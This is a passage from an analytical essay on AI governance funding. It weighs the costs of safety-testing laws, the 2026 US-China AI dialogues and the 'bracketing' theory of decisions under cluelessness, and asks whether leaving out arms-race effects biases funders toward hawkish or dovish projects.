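Alexander estimates the burden of laws like California's SB 53, which make the biggest developers publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results. Alexander guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar testing, had annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. If testing costs a large company $25 million, it would add about 0.1 percent to the cost of training a next-generation model, which might be $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay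 would matter more, and suggested 1 percent in total. Stricter rules, with outside auditors and chip tracking, might add another 1 percent.

A tenfold American advantage in computing power would then fall to about 9.8 times. On the conversion used above, that would shorten the United States' lead by between three and six days. Ending the chip controls would shorten it by around a hundred times as much, and Alexander finds it odd that some of the people who fear safety laws most are unworried about selling the chips.

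The estimate is informal and comes from somebody who wants such laws to pass, so the true cost may be higher. If it is 10 percent instead of 2, the loss is two to four weeks. If ten separate rules each cost 10 percent, the advantage falls from 10 times to less than 4 and the loss is five to ten months, which would matter. Alexander concedes that rules that burdensome might come one day, perhaps when China has solved its chip shortage.

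Licensing is the most likely way to get there, and the 1 percent figure doesn't cover it. Developers who have to wait 60 days for a licence to release a model can start research on the next one in the meantime. But if they need the licence before training, they may lose close to the full 60 days, ten to twenty times the loss from the testing rules. A cap on the size of training runs would set them back even further, and by more each year as they acquired more chips. But the rival may have rules of its own. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that China already requires licences for certain AI systems.

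Alexander also thinks it is too early to know whether the effect on the American lead is positive or negative. SB 53 requires developers to report how they protect their unreleased models from theft, which makes the models harder for Chinese spies to steal. Visible American concern about safety might strengthen Chinese officials who also want more of it. And a modest law now might prevent a minor disaster that would provoke a much harsher law later. A US lead is different from a calm race, but a testing law that shifts the lead by a few days in an unknown direction can't do much to the race through that shift. A funder can round this effect to zero because it is small, which is a much better reason than not knowing its sign.

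The fight over passing a law can also affect the race. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before release, ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Transformer says the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded the site. When Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, the moratorium's supporters made the same argument. Lawfare quotes one lobbyist complaining that a fractured state-by-state system would slow the country in its race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this narrative limits how ambitious domestic rules can be and reduces international initiatives to statements of principle.

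Each new AI bill may prompt another round of advertisements about the Chinese threat, a real race effect that safety campaigners rarely count. Polling gives some reason to think the effect is modest. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) reports that a majority of American voters, when made to choose in April 2026, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists' groups. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43 percent of adults think it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22 percent think it not too important or not important at all. If years of race advertising were persuading the public, enthusiasm for the race would probably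 be higher.

Polls like these can't show what voters would have thought without the advertisements, and the people who decide how fast to build AI aren't representative of voters. The advertisements may be aimed at legislators rather than voters, and could influence even legislators who doubt that their constituents fear China, if they expect their opponents to claim that they do at the next election.

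Theory supports the idea that a common minimum standard for domestic companies calms the race. In Gan's model from the last section, a rule that binds everyone slows the race far more than one company's restraint does. But a duty to test and report doesn't directly limit how fast companies move, and none of these sources measures whether companies under SB 53 have become more careful or less hurried. A light testing law seems perhaps 55 to 60 percent likely to calm the race, with a range of effects much narrower than plus or minus 30 points. The briefing campaign has a wider range because of its briefings, and the campaigners would avoid most of the risk if they could win the same law by talking about consumer protection.

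### Talks between the United States and China

Diplomacy is the only kind of project that directly targets the race, but it can still push either way. Talks can prevent misunderstandings and, with luck, lead to limits that neither side would accept alone. They can also make things worse if leaders hold them instead of showing restraint, or cite them when asked why they haven't slowed down.

The two countries have some concerns in common that they could discuss. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries in their original languages, coding each passage for the risks and policies it mentions. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on some, such as the need for AI systems to be transparent to their users. The documents date from before the Trump administration dropped much of its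 predecessor's policy, and the coding depended on the researchers' judgement. More importantly, two countries can agree about a danger and still race, as in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where both teams know that cutting safety is dangerous.

The US and Chinese governments met often in 2026 but made few commitments. After the May summit in Beijing there was talk of "standard guardrails", but The Next Web reported no agreement on what they would cover and no signed text. In September the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two countries to use their coming dialogue to discuss the pace of AI development. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on the day of the Washington summit that month, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that "I want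 to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China agreed. China's position seems to have been different, since The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the same summit.

The summit between Trump and Xi produced a Super Intelligence Dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

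US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that there was no commitment to slow down. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

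On 19 November in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that there should be "minimum guardrails". According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that they "didn't get into the definition" of the minimum. The same day, Trump said he opposed and wouldn't allow strong regulations that seek to control or suppress superintelligence.

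An optimist would point out that Trump wanted no change in September but at least minimum guardrails in November. The dialogue may not explain that shift, because a lot else happened in those eight weeks, and he may simply have found a phrase that commits him to nothing. A pessimist would say that the friendly summits and undefined guardrails are cover for racing, since there are new chip restrictions and no slowdown.

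The pessimist's case is weaker than it looks, because talks can serve as cover only if they replace some restraint that would otherwise have happened. There is no sign that the American government was about to restrain itself before the dialogue began, and Trump had publicly ruled it out. The danger may be greater later if a serious accident creates pressure for a binding limit, since officials could point to the incident channel and say that they are already dealing with the problem. Meanwhile, a working channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, which would be valuable even if neither side slowed down.

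Public opinion doesn't do much to help international cooperation on AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey across several countries, found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK prefer international rules for AI to national ones, but Chinese respondents prefer national rules and Americans have no clear preference. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, recommends small practical steps like those the United States and the Soviet Union managed during the cold war, arguing that the race narrative makes it hard to pursue cooperation without appearing to give something away. Bernie Sanders met this problem in 2026, when conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" for appearing with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI, as Transformer reports.

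All of this evidence concerns what governments did, and it doesn't show whether any governance project caused it. The Center for American Progress asked for a discussion of pacing, but the governments haven't announced one. Researchers and former officials from the two countries have also held unofficial dialogues for years. These may have made official talks easier, but none of the sources here compares a negotiation that had such help with one that didn't. A funder might put the chance that supporting talks eases the race at 60 to 65 percent, mainly because talks could help in an obvious way and don't seem to be backfiring in the most obvious way. The expected effect may still be tiny, because the dialogue would probably have gone ahead without the funder's money.

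Verification, meaning ways for each side to check what the other is doing, should in theory be more promising, since a state winding down a race has to convince its rival that it is doing so. One proposal is to tag AI chips so that governments can track their location and use. Alexander calls this a key technology for monitoring a future international pause, and adds that it would also make it much easier to stop chips from being smuggled to China. There is currently no pause treaty to enforce, so a funder who pays for the tags now should expect Washington to use them first against smugglers.

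## Setting unclear effects aside without saying they cancel

A funder who accepts that race effects don't cancel may still feel that they shouldn't count against the campaign. The testing law does some good, and it's hard to see why having no idea how to weigh the race effects should undermine the case for it. *Bracketing Cluelessness* develops this thought into a theory of choice in which we decide by the consequences we can compare. It offers bracketing as an alternative to maximising expected value, not as a rough method for doing so.

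### Bednets and wishes

Their main example comes from Mogensen. You can donate to a charity that hands out bednets against malaria or to one that grants wishes to critically ill children. Suppose the bednets do 10 units of good by saving a child, and the wish is worth 1 unit to another child. But saving children might also increase the population, and a larger population might use up the world's resources, leaving future generations with −100 units instead of 50.

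Suppose the chance of this is 30 percent if you pay for the wish and anywhere from 20 to 80 percent if you pay for the bednets. The future is then worth 5 units with the wish and between −70 and 20 with the bednets. Adding the children, the wish is worth 6 in total and the bednets between −60 and 30, so neither is better on every reasonable probability assignment. (The paper's own range starts at 30 percent instead of 20. That looks like a slip, because the bednets could then never be better for the future than the wish, and the example needs the future to be unclear.)

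Most of us would still pay for the bednets. The theory explains this by dividing the consequences among *locations of value*, the people or other things that can fare better or worse. The locations here are the child with malaria, the child with the wish, and future generations taken together. The comparison is clear for the two children, at 10 units against 1, but unclear for future generations. If we leave future generations out, the bednets are the better choice.

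A location could be a whole person, a short episode in someone's life, or a region of space and time. The paper mostly discusses people ("beneficiaries"), but suggests that regions may work better because what we do affects who will exist.

### Two ways of leaving things out

In *bottom-up bracketing*, we consider each location separately. We keep a location if one option is at least as good for it as the other on every probability assignment, and drop it otherwise. We then add up the effects at the remaining locations and compare the options on that total.

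*Top-down bracketing* examines groups of locations. A group is clear if one option is at least as good for the group's total on every assignment. We take the clear groups that aren't part of a larger clear group, and rank one option above another only if it is at least as good for each of these groups and better for at least one. In the charity example, the two children form the only such group, so both versions favour the bednets.

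The authors prefer the top-down version, because the bottom-up version can choose an option that is certain to do less good. Each cell in the table lists what three people get. The probability of the event could be anything from 0 to 1.

| | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| Option B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

Option B provides 20 units in total whatever happens, and option A only 11. The second person does better with A if the event happens and better with B if it doesn't, and the reverse is true for the third person. Bottom-up bracketing therefore drops them both and considers only the first person, who gets 1 unit from A and nothing from B, so it favours A. This violates *statewise dominance*, the principle that an option is better if it does more good however things turn out. Top-down bracketing favours B, because B is clearly better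 for the three people taken together.

One could try to repair the bottom-up version by following the overall total whenever it is clear and dropping locations only when it isn't. The paper rejects this repair because adding a fourth person with a large and unclear stake would make the overall total unclear. The repaired rule would then go back to choosing A, even though B is still certain to do more good for the first three people.

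The top-down version has its own odd result. Suppose the fourth person is instead like the first, getting 1 unit from A and nothing from B. Top-down bracketing then favours A for the first two people and A for the last two, but B for all four. The authors accept this, because the effects on the second and third people strongly favour B only when we consider them together. In practice, if one team approved a project based on its domestic effects and another approved it based on its foreign effects, a funder couldn't assume that the project is good.

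The philosopher Brian Hedden has a more basic objection to this reasoning. When it is merely unclear how the options compare for one person, a small benefit to someone else needn't settle the choice because, in Hedden's words, "there was no tie to be broken." In the same way, 5 more points of direct benefit needn't settle whether to fund the campaign.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* replies that Hedden assumes what he needs to prove, since the proposal is that an unclear comparison provides no reason either way. That seems right, but it gives no reason to accept the proposal. The paper argues for the proposal mainly by showing that bracketing fits common sense in cases like the bednets.

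### Rankings that go in a circle

Both versions can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. The paper's example involves two people and an event that could again have any probability.

| | First person | Second person, if the event happens | Second person, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

When we compare A with B, or B with C, it is unclear which option is better for the second person, so we go by what is better for the first person and rank A above B and B above C. But the second person is clearly better off with C than with A, by 8 or 10 units, which outweighs the first person's loss of 2, so we rank C above A. The rankings form a circle because we set the second person aside in the first two comparisons but not in the third.

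Some philosophers think the meaning of "better than" prevents it from going in a circle. The paper replies that its ranking can be about which option to choose from a pair, rather than which is better. With three or more options, it suggests ruling out an option only if another one beats it and also beats everything that it beats. This rule permits all three of A, B and C, but it would exclude a slightly worse copy of A, because A beats the copy and everything the copy beats.

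The circle would be more worrying if it led people to end up with something worse than they already had. Suppose a funder is committed to project A and knows that three offers will come in turn. The first is to swap A for a slightly worse version of A. If the funder refuses, the second is to swap A for B, and if the funder refuses that too, the third is to swap A for C. A funder who reached the third offer would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the funder would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between the worse version of A and B, and bracketing favours the worse version of A. The funder accepts it, even though refusing all three offers would have kept A.

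The paper avoids this by applying overall expected value before bracketing. The funder first discards every plan that involves choosing something clearly worse overall than another plan they could follow through on. C is clearly better than A overall, by 6 or 8 units, which rules out keeping A and also swapping it for the worse version. The funder can still take B or wait for C, and bracketing favours B.

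This works, but it sometimes goes against the original ranking. Bracketing favours the slightly worse version of A over B when those are the only two options, yet here the funder ends up with B. The authors also aren't confident that they have found the right rule for a series of decisions. Their rule may fail to recommend gathering information that would make an unclear comparison clear. That would be a serious drawback for a funder who could pay for research on race effects before deciding about the campaign.

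### Who receives the campaign's benefits?

*Bracketing Cluelessness* discusses AI only briefly, and the discussion isn't encouraging for the campaign. It quotes Greaves and MacAskill, who doubted that any reasonable set of beliefs would include one on which work against AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. The paper calls this confidence unjustified, because attempts to prevent catastrophes can backfire. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and publicising catastrophic risks might give ideas to people who want to cause harm. The paper concludes that bracketing favours work with more immediate benefits.

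They are mainly concerned with the far future, whereas an AI catastrophe might kill people alive today. So it isn't obvious that we should drop the campaign's effects, since that depends on what the locations are.

Suppose first that they are people. A catastrophe that the testing law might prevent would kill the same people as one that a fiercer race might cause. For a 30-year-old teacher in Lagos, the direct benefit lowers her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and the race effect could raise or lower it by up to 0.3. Together, they could do anything from raising her chance of death by 0.2 percentage points to lowering it by 0.4. (These are the minus 20 and plus 40 points of the earlier sections.) The comparison is therefore unclear for her, for everyone else the catastrophe would kill, and for any group of them. The direct benefit can't be counted on its own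 for anyone, because everyone who receives it is also exposed to the race.

Bracketing sets almost everyone aside, so a few people with much smaller stakes could determine which option it favours. Suppose the money would otherwise pay for better pain relief in a hospice whose patients will die before anyone builds the dangerous systems. These patients are the only people for whom the comparison is clear, and they are worse off if the funder chooses the campaign. Bracketing therefore favours the hospice, whatever the campaign might do for the other eight billion people.

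Dividing the consequences by time helps the campaign slightly. Suppose that 2 of its 10 points come from flaws that testers find in the first year, before the rival has had time to react. Someone saved this way might have 40 years left to live, but nearly all of those years fall in later periods, when the race effect makes it unclear whether the campaign is good or bad. Only the rest of the first year, perhaps six months on average, falls in the period when the campaign clearly helps. Six months is an eightieth of 40 years, so the clear part of the benefit is an eightieth of the 2 points, or about 0.025 points instead of 10. The campaign still beats doing nothing, but many other projects would beat it.

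It is also hard to see why calendar years should matter in this way. Clifton thinks that bracketing is much more likely to give an answer with regions of space and time than with people, but he concedes that such regions don't seem morally relevant.

### Treating causal channels as locations

A funder who proposes to leave out the race is dividing a campaign's effects by how they come about, not by person or year. We could represent this by treating each causal channel as a location. This departs from the paper, because a channel can't fare well or badly, and one person can gain through one channel and lose through another. The paper suggests that one might bracket things other than beneficiaries, such as states of the world or reasons for acting, but it doesn't work out a version for channels.

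Suppose the campaign has two channels, a direct benefit of 10 points and a race effect of anywhere from minus 30 to plus 30. Only the direct benefit is clear, and the combined effect is unclear. Both versions of bracketing therefore favour the campaign because of the direct benefit. The funder wanted this result, and it doesn't require the false premise that the expected race effect is zero.

But the race effect is made up of several channels. Suppose the rival's reaction to the briefings is worth between minus 30 and minus 5 points, and greater caution among domestic officials between 0 and plus 35. If the two can vary independently, their sum still runs from minus 30 to plus 30, so the funder's view of the overall race effect hasn't changed. The table shows every group of channels.

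| Group of channels | Points | The campaign is |
|---|---|---|
| Direct benefit | +10 | better than nothing |
| Rival's reaction | −30 to −5 | worse than nothing |
| Officials' caution | 0 to +35 | at least as good as nothing |
| Direct benefit and caution | +10 to +45 | better than nothing |
| Direct benefit and reaction | −20 to +5 | unclear |
| Reaction and caution | −30 to +30 | unclear |
| All three | −20 to +40 | unclear |

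Two clear groups aren't part of any larger clear group. The direct benefit and the officials' caution together favour the campaign, and the rival's reaction alone opposes it. Because these groups conflict, top-down bracketing gives no verdict. Bottom-up bracketing doesn't give one either. It keeps all three channels because each is clear on its own, and their total is unclear.

The assumption of independence matters here. Perhaps the reaction and the caution both depend on how vivid the briefings are, so that the strongest reaction (minus 30) always comes with the most caution (plus 35), the mildest (minus 5) comes with none, and the cases in between lie on a straight line. If so, the campaign as a whole is worth between 5 and 15 points, which beats doing nothing on every assignment, and we don't need bracketing. A funder could learn more by asking what the two parts of the race effect have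 in common than by deciding which to leave out.

### Is there a right way to divide the effects?

DiGiovanni, who himself helped develop the theory, had raised this kind of problem in 2025 about a rougher version of the idea. You might say that you are confident the bednets save lives and clueless about their other effects, which favours the bednets. But you could equally say that you are confident they make one particular wonderful future less likely, by adding to the risk of extinction, and clueless about everything else they do, which counts against them. He argued that we won't get much guidance unless there is some reason to prefer one way of dividing the effects.

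The same trick works on the campaign. Suppose the rival's reaction consists of less careful releases (minus 12 to minus 1), faster development (minus 13 to minus 2) and more secrecy (minus 5 to minus 2). If these too can vary independently, they add up to the same range as before, minus 30 to minus 5. The funder could then group all the campaign's effects by subject. One group would contain testing and the rival's less careful releases, which both affect how safe released systems are. Another would contain the officials' caution and the rival's haste, which both affect the speed of development.

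| How the funder divides the effects | Channels | Result of bracketing |
|---|---|---|
| By intention | Direct benefit (+10); race (−30 to +30) | Fund the campaign |
| By who responds | Direct benefit (+10); rival's reaction (−30 to −5); officials' caution (0 to +35) | No verdict |
| By subject | Safety of releases (−2 to +9); speed (−13 to +33); secrecy (−5 to −2) | Don't fund the campaign |

Under the last division, secrecy is the only clear channel, and every group that includes another channel is unclear. Both versions of bracketing therefore oppose the campaign because of an effect worth at most 5 points. All three divisions describe the same campaign and the same beliefs, and the campaign's total value is between minus 20 and plus 40 under each.

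A funder can't easily justify keeping the direct benefit separate by saying that it is the campaign's purpose. What a campaigner intends has no obvious bearing on how good the consequences are, and it is hard to justify a special status for intended consequences within a theory based only on consequences. The funder would have to defend the first division on other grounds, such as what the funder is responsible for or which effects someone has measured. Those may be good grounds, but they don't come from the theory of bracketing.

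DiGiovanni also warns against using the theory to justify counting only first-order effects. A comparison that looks clear on the first-order effects at some location can become unclear once we consider everything that happens there, and the comparison can be clear at a location that only indirect effects reach. Clifton makes the same point about bednets. If saving poor people's lives leads to more meat-eating, we may have to count the suffering of farmed animals too.

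So the funder can't drop the rival's reaction just because it is indirect. Suppose better evidence narrowed it to between minus 20 and minus 12 points, while the response of domestic officials could be anything from minus 20 to plus 35. The direct benefit and the rival's reaction would then form the only clear group that isn't part of a larger clear group. Their combined effect would be between minus 10 and minus 2, so bracketing would count against the campaign. If passing the tests makes companies complacent, the range of the direct benefit could also extend below zero, and it too would then drop out when we consider it alone.

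### The case for persons

The best answer to the worry about arbitrary divisions is to choose the locations for a moral reason before seeing which option that choice favours. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's competition, argues that the locations should be persons, since they are what an altruist cares about. For each person, we first consider everything an option might do to them, including indirect and long-term effects. We drop the person only if the comparison is unclear after counting all these effects.

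The essay defends the bottom-up version, which those who proposed the theory reject, and accepts that this version violates statewise dominance. In the example with options A and B, the first person would object to B. The second and third people, if they knew only what we know, could not object to either option on the basis of their own welfare. The only complaint is therefore about B, so we should choose A.

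Impartial Partially supports this with an example about infinitely many people, with exactly one at each whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everyone becomes 100 units better off, there is still exactly one person at each level, so someone who looks only at the list of levels would see no improvement. We therefore lose something important if we pool people before comparing how each of them fares.

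That seems right, but it doesn't show that people whose prospects are unclear should count for nothing, and the essay concedes that these infinite cases don't establish the theory by themselves. In the example with A and B, if the second and third people could agree in advance to share whatever they got, each would receive 10 units from B and only 5 from A, so both would clearly want B. People often can't share their welfare, but it would still be strange if B's 20 units counted for nothing merely because we don't know which of the two will get them.

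The essay's more convincing criticism is that the top-down version lets a clear group with one member block a verdict as easily as a group that includes almost everyone. *Bracketing Cluelessness* allows that there may be other reasonable ways to combine the groups, but does not explore them.

Clifton found the case for the bottom-up version compelling but wanted to hear more about people who will exist only if we choose one of the options. Suppose Alice will have a happy life if the campaign goes ahead and will never exist otherwise. If not existing counts as a welfare of zero, Alice is clearly better off with the campaign, so she stays in the sum. But countless other people also stay in the sum, including some who will exist only without the campaign, and the total effect on all of them is probably unclear.

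Impartial Partially doubts that people who never exist have any level of welfare, even zero. But if Alice, a possible person, would have a terrible life, that surely gives us a reason not to bring it about, so we can't simply ignore such people. Impartial Partially accepts that the overall comparison will then sometimes be unclear, and considers this the correct result in those cases. MichaelStJules proposed matching people across outcomes by what they have in common, such as shared ancestry, which would let us drop many more of them from the comparison. Impartial Partially rejects making up a counterpart for Alice, because the aim was to take her seriously as an individual.

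Crisford raised another problem in the comments. Suppose you can have a tasty snack by doing something that also leaves broken glass in the ground, which will very probably injure someone in a hundred years. It will also have large, unclear effects on the long-term future, which might make the injured person's life as a whole go better or worse. We therefore leave that person out of the decision and consider only your snack, so it seems that you *ought* to leave the glass in the ground. Crisford would rather exclude effects based on how vague their probabilities are than on whom they happen to.

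Impartial Partially replied that we wouldn't feel clueless about someone who was going to step on the glass tomorrow, and that a future society in which people still step on glass can't be very different from ours. There are also moral rules against injuring people, whatever the total consequences. Buhler then asked whether we should drop the snack-eater too, since we don't know that the snack makes their life better overall. If so, bracketing with persons can guide us only when we know an act's net effect on at least one person's whole life.

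That condition is hard for the campaign to meet. The direct benefit and the race effect both affect every living person, so the person-centred version sets aside the teacher in Lagos and nearly everyone else. Under this version, the funder can't choose a convenient division, but can't count the 10 points either.

### How strong is the reason that remains?

Suppose a funder nevertheless finds a good argument for treating the race as a single channel. Bracketing then favours the campaign, though perhaps less strongly than if the race effects cancelled. DiGiovanni thinks so because he still cares about the effects he sets aside. They give him some reasons on each side, and he can't tell how they balance.

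Impartial Partially replies that this argument would prove too much. Suppose an act saves a life, and a fair coin determines whether it also does enormous good or harm in the distant future. The distant effects won't actually cancel, yet most of us would still think saving the life is just as urgent. It isn't clear why vague odds should weaken the reason to save the life if exact odds don't.

However, only the exact odds guarantee that the act has a positive expected value. Suppose the alternative to the campaign is the scheme for training AI testers, now worth 8 points instead of 10. If the race effect were a fair coin toss between minus 30 and plus 30, the campaign would be better than the scheme by 2 points in expectation. If the funder has merely bracketed the race, the campaign could be anything from 28 points worse than the scheme to 32 points better. Bracketing favours the campaign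 in both cases, but the funder could reasonably give up a 2-point advantage much more readily in the second, for instance because the scheme's staff are more trustworthy or because the funder has promised to support it.

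## Does leaving out race effects favour hawkish projects?

A funder who leaves out race effects may bias the choice between projects as well as misjudge each one. One could argue that the bias favours *hawkish projects*, which aim to strengthen one state's AI position against a rival or to weaken the rival's. When investigators seize smuggled chips or stop a spy from copying a model, the funder can count the chips and the secrets. The main harm is the rival's reaction, which the funder ignores because it is a race effect. A *de-escalating project* aims to reduce competition between AI developers or states. Its main benefit is a calmer race, which the funder also ignores.

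Suppose that enforcing export controls has a direct benefit of 10 points but provokes a reaction with an expected harm of 12 points. A scheme that lets the United States and China check each other's AI projects has a direct benefit of 1 point and also reduces harm from the race by 15 points. In total, the scheme is worth 16 points and enforcement is worth −2. A funder who ignored race effects would compare only the direct benefits and fund enforcement.

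### Four projects

Using that example to support the charge would be circular, so we should look at a wider range of projects. The scores here are also invented. They are the points each project has left once a funder has removed the race effects.

| Project | Score | What the funder counts | What the funder leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control enforcement | 10 | Chips kept from careless buyers; a longer lead for the home country | The rival's own chip industry, secrecy and retaliation |
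| Domestic licensing | 8 | Dangerous systems that a regulator stops | The rival catching up; calmer competition at home |
| State crash programme to win the race | 2 | Better protection against theft; closer inspection | Winning; the rush on both sides |
| US–China verification | 1 | Inspectors and tools that are also useful at home | Restraint that each side can check |

Enforcement means paying people to catch chip smugglers. Some of the chips would have gone to criminals or to small developers with no safety staff, and keeping chips from them is worth 3 points. The other 7 points come from protecting the home country's lead, which gives its developers more time for testing.

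Licensing scores 8 because the regulator can refuse to license a system that fails its tests. The funder has set aside the usual objection that the rival will catch up in the meantime.

In the crash programme, a government moves the best developers to one guarded site and spends whatever it takes to build superintelligence first. The funder leaves out this purpose because it is so obviously about the race. The site would be harder for thieves to break into and easier for inspectors to watch, and those advantages are worth 2 points.

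Verification gets one point because its inspectors and chip-tracking tools might also catch a dangerous project at home. Its main purpose, letting each side slow down without having to trust the other, doesn't count toward the score.

The charge is therefore partly right, since a hawkish project ranks first and the de-escalating one ranks last. But the crash programme, the most openly hawkish of the four, scores only 2, while licensing, which many hawks oppose, scores 8. The rule favours projects whose downsides come from their effects on the race, and it penalises projects meant to change the race, whether by winning it or by calming it.

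Hawks also have a reason to object. Opponents of state AI laws argue that these laws would help China get ahead, and a funder who leaves out race effects never has to consider whether that is true. To someone who thinks the benefit to China is the most important fact about AI regulation, the method looks biased towards doves.

### Where the direct benefit ends

The scores are also inconsistent. The funder counted the lead that enforcement protects, but not the lead that licensing gives up or the lead that the crash programme might win. The mistake is easy to make because catching smugglers looks like ordinary police work, while a crash programme looks like racing.

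Suppose licensing loses 1 point's worth of lead and the crash programme gains 15. To be consistent, the funder has to count leads for every project or for none. The funder could also count incidents between the rivals, such as one state mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Perhaps verification prevents 8 points' worth of these incidents, while enforcement causes 3 points' worth and the crash programme causes 6 by making everyone more suspicious.

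| What counts as direct | Enforcement | Licensing | Crash programme | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads, for enforcement only | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| No leads | 3 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| All leads | 10 | 7 | 17 | 1 |
| Incidents, but no leads | 0 | 8 | −4 | 9 |

Each project comes first in one of the rows. Other numbers wouldn't give such a neat result, but the ranking would still depend heavily on which effects the funder counts as race effects. Enforcement loses 7 of its 10 points if keeping a lead counts as one. Verification goes from last to first if incidents between rivals don't count as race effects.

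Taken literally, "race effect" covers only the speed, secrecy and carelessness of AI development. Denying chips to a rival changes how fast the rival develops AI, but a war that starts with a false alarm needn't change any of the three. The literal definition so supports the last row, and a funder who applied it strictly would be *harder* on hawkish projects than on verification.

The hawkish tilt comes from a looser habit of treating whatever a project does to the rival as direct and whatever the rival does in return as part of the race. This is tempting because the first step is much easier to measure. Customs officers can report how many chips they seized, but nobody can report how much more suspicious the seizures made officials in Beijing. We can therefore be more confident about the first step, but that doesn't justify leaving out the second.

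### How funders and analysts draw the line

If evaluators had this habit, we would expect them to count race effects in their published reasoning when those effects help a hawkish project and omit them when they hurt it. I found one fairly good example and several cases that don't fit.

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises the US government on AI and security. In its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy agrees with the former navy secretary Richard Danzig that national-security officials often care too much about technological superiority. It lists arms-race dynamics among the dangers that single-minded pursuit of superiority could worsen, and part of its case for the grant is that better advice could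 reduce these dangers.

The page also lists risks, including that CSET might bring on premature regulation by drawing attention to the connection between security and AI. The list omits the risk that the same attention might make officials keener to race. Yet CSET's founding team included Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan, both of whom Transformer links to the 2022 chip controls.

This looks uneven, since the grant page counts race effects as a benefit but not as a risk. But the page is a public summary that CSET staff reviewed before publication, so the funder may have discussed more risks in private. It is also unclear whether the chip controls made the race worse.

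The same funder's staff did count race effects elsewhere. Four years after investigating the CSET grant, Muehlhauser published a personal list of policies, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), which left out subsidies for American chip factories and AI research. He had weakly favoured these subsidies a year earlier, but had come to expect them to do net harm, partly because they would probably bring advanced AI sooner. He also left out hardware export controls, which he thought had pros and cons, though he noted that some of the policies he recommended might depend on them.

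The list is mostly domestic measures, such as licences, tests and incident reports. It includes no new international agreements because Muehlhauser hadn't seen a proposal that looked both feasible and effective. He expected any global rules to start with the United States adopting a good policy and then persuading other countries to join, as it had with the chip controls.

The result resembles the "no leads" row above, with licensing at the top and neither the crash programme nor verification favoured. But Muehlhauser reached it by weighing effects on the pace of AI and asking what governments would agree to. So we can't infer from a funder's choices alone that it ignored the race.

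Someone who weighs race effects can also end up with nearly the opposite ranking. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Marsh puts preparing for an agreement with China near the top. Marsh recommends a registry of where advanced chips are and who owns them, and designing equipment that lets data centres run existing models but not train new ones, so that governments could enforce a pause without shutting data centres down entirely.

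Marsh puts export controls in a separate group of low-confidence policies, citing "significant sign-uncertainty". The group also includes a national crash programme and protecting secrets. Marsh thinks a crash programme might reduce competition between American companies, but could also concentrate power or be incompetent. Better security would prevent theft but make AI progress harder for outsiders to see. It might also speed up the race, because a developer who expects a rival to steal its models has less reason to rush ahead. Unlike a funder who relies on the cancellation argument, Marsh declines to recommend a policy when the sign of its race effect is unknown.

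Founders Pledge, which advises donors, considers different effects when it assesses different projects. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth about $1.16 million in total. Three pay for better independent testing of AI models, including work for the EU's AI Office; one pays for polling and publicity to defend Britain's AI safety institutions; and one helps around 130 organisations coordinate. The explanation of these grants mentions no race effects in either direction. An opponent of European regulation would say it left out the main drawback.

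But when the same organisation writes about diplomacy, the race is the main subject. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* discusses unofficial dialogues between experts from rival states. It describes correcting the misperceptions that lead states to arm against each other as one of the main benefits. The organisation has made or advised on several grants for such dialogues, including $100,000 for one on AI that the Brookings Institution organised. The choice to count or set aside race effects favours whichever project is under discussion, and here that helps doves.

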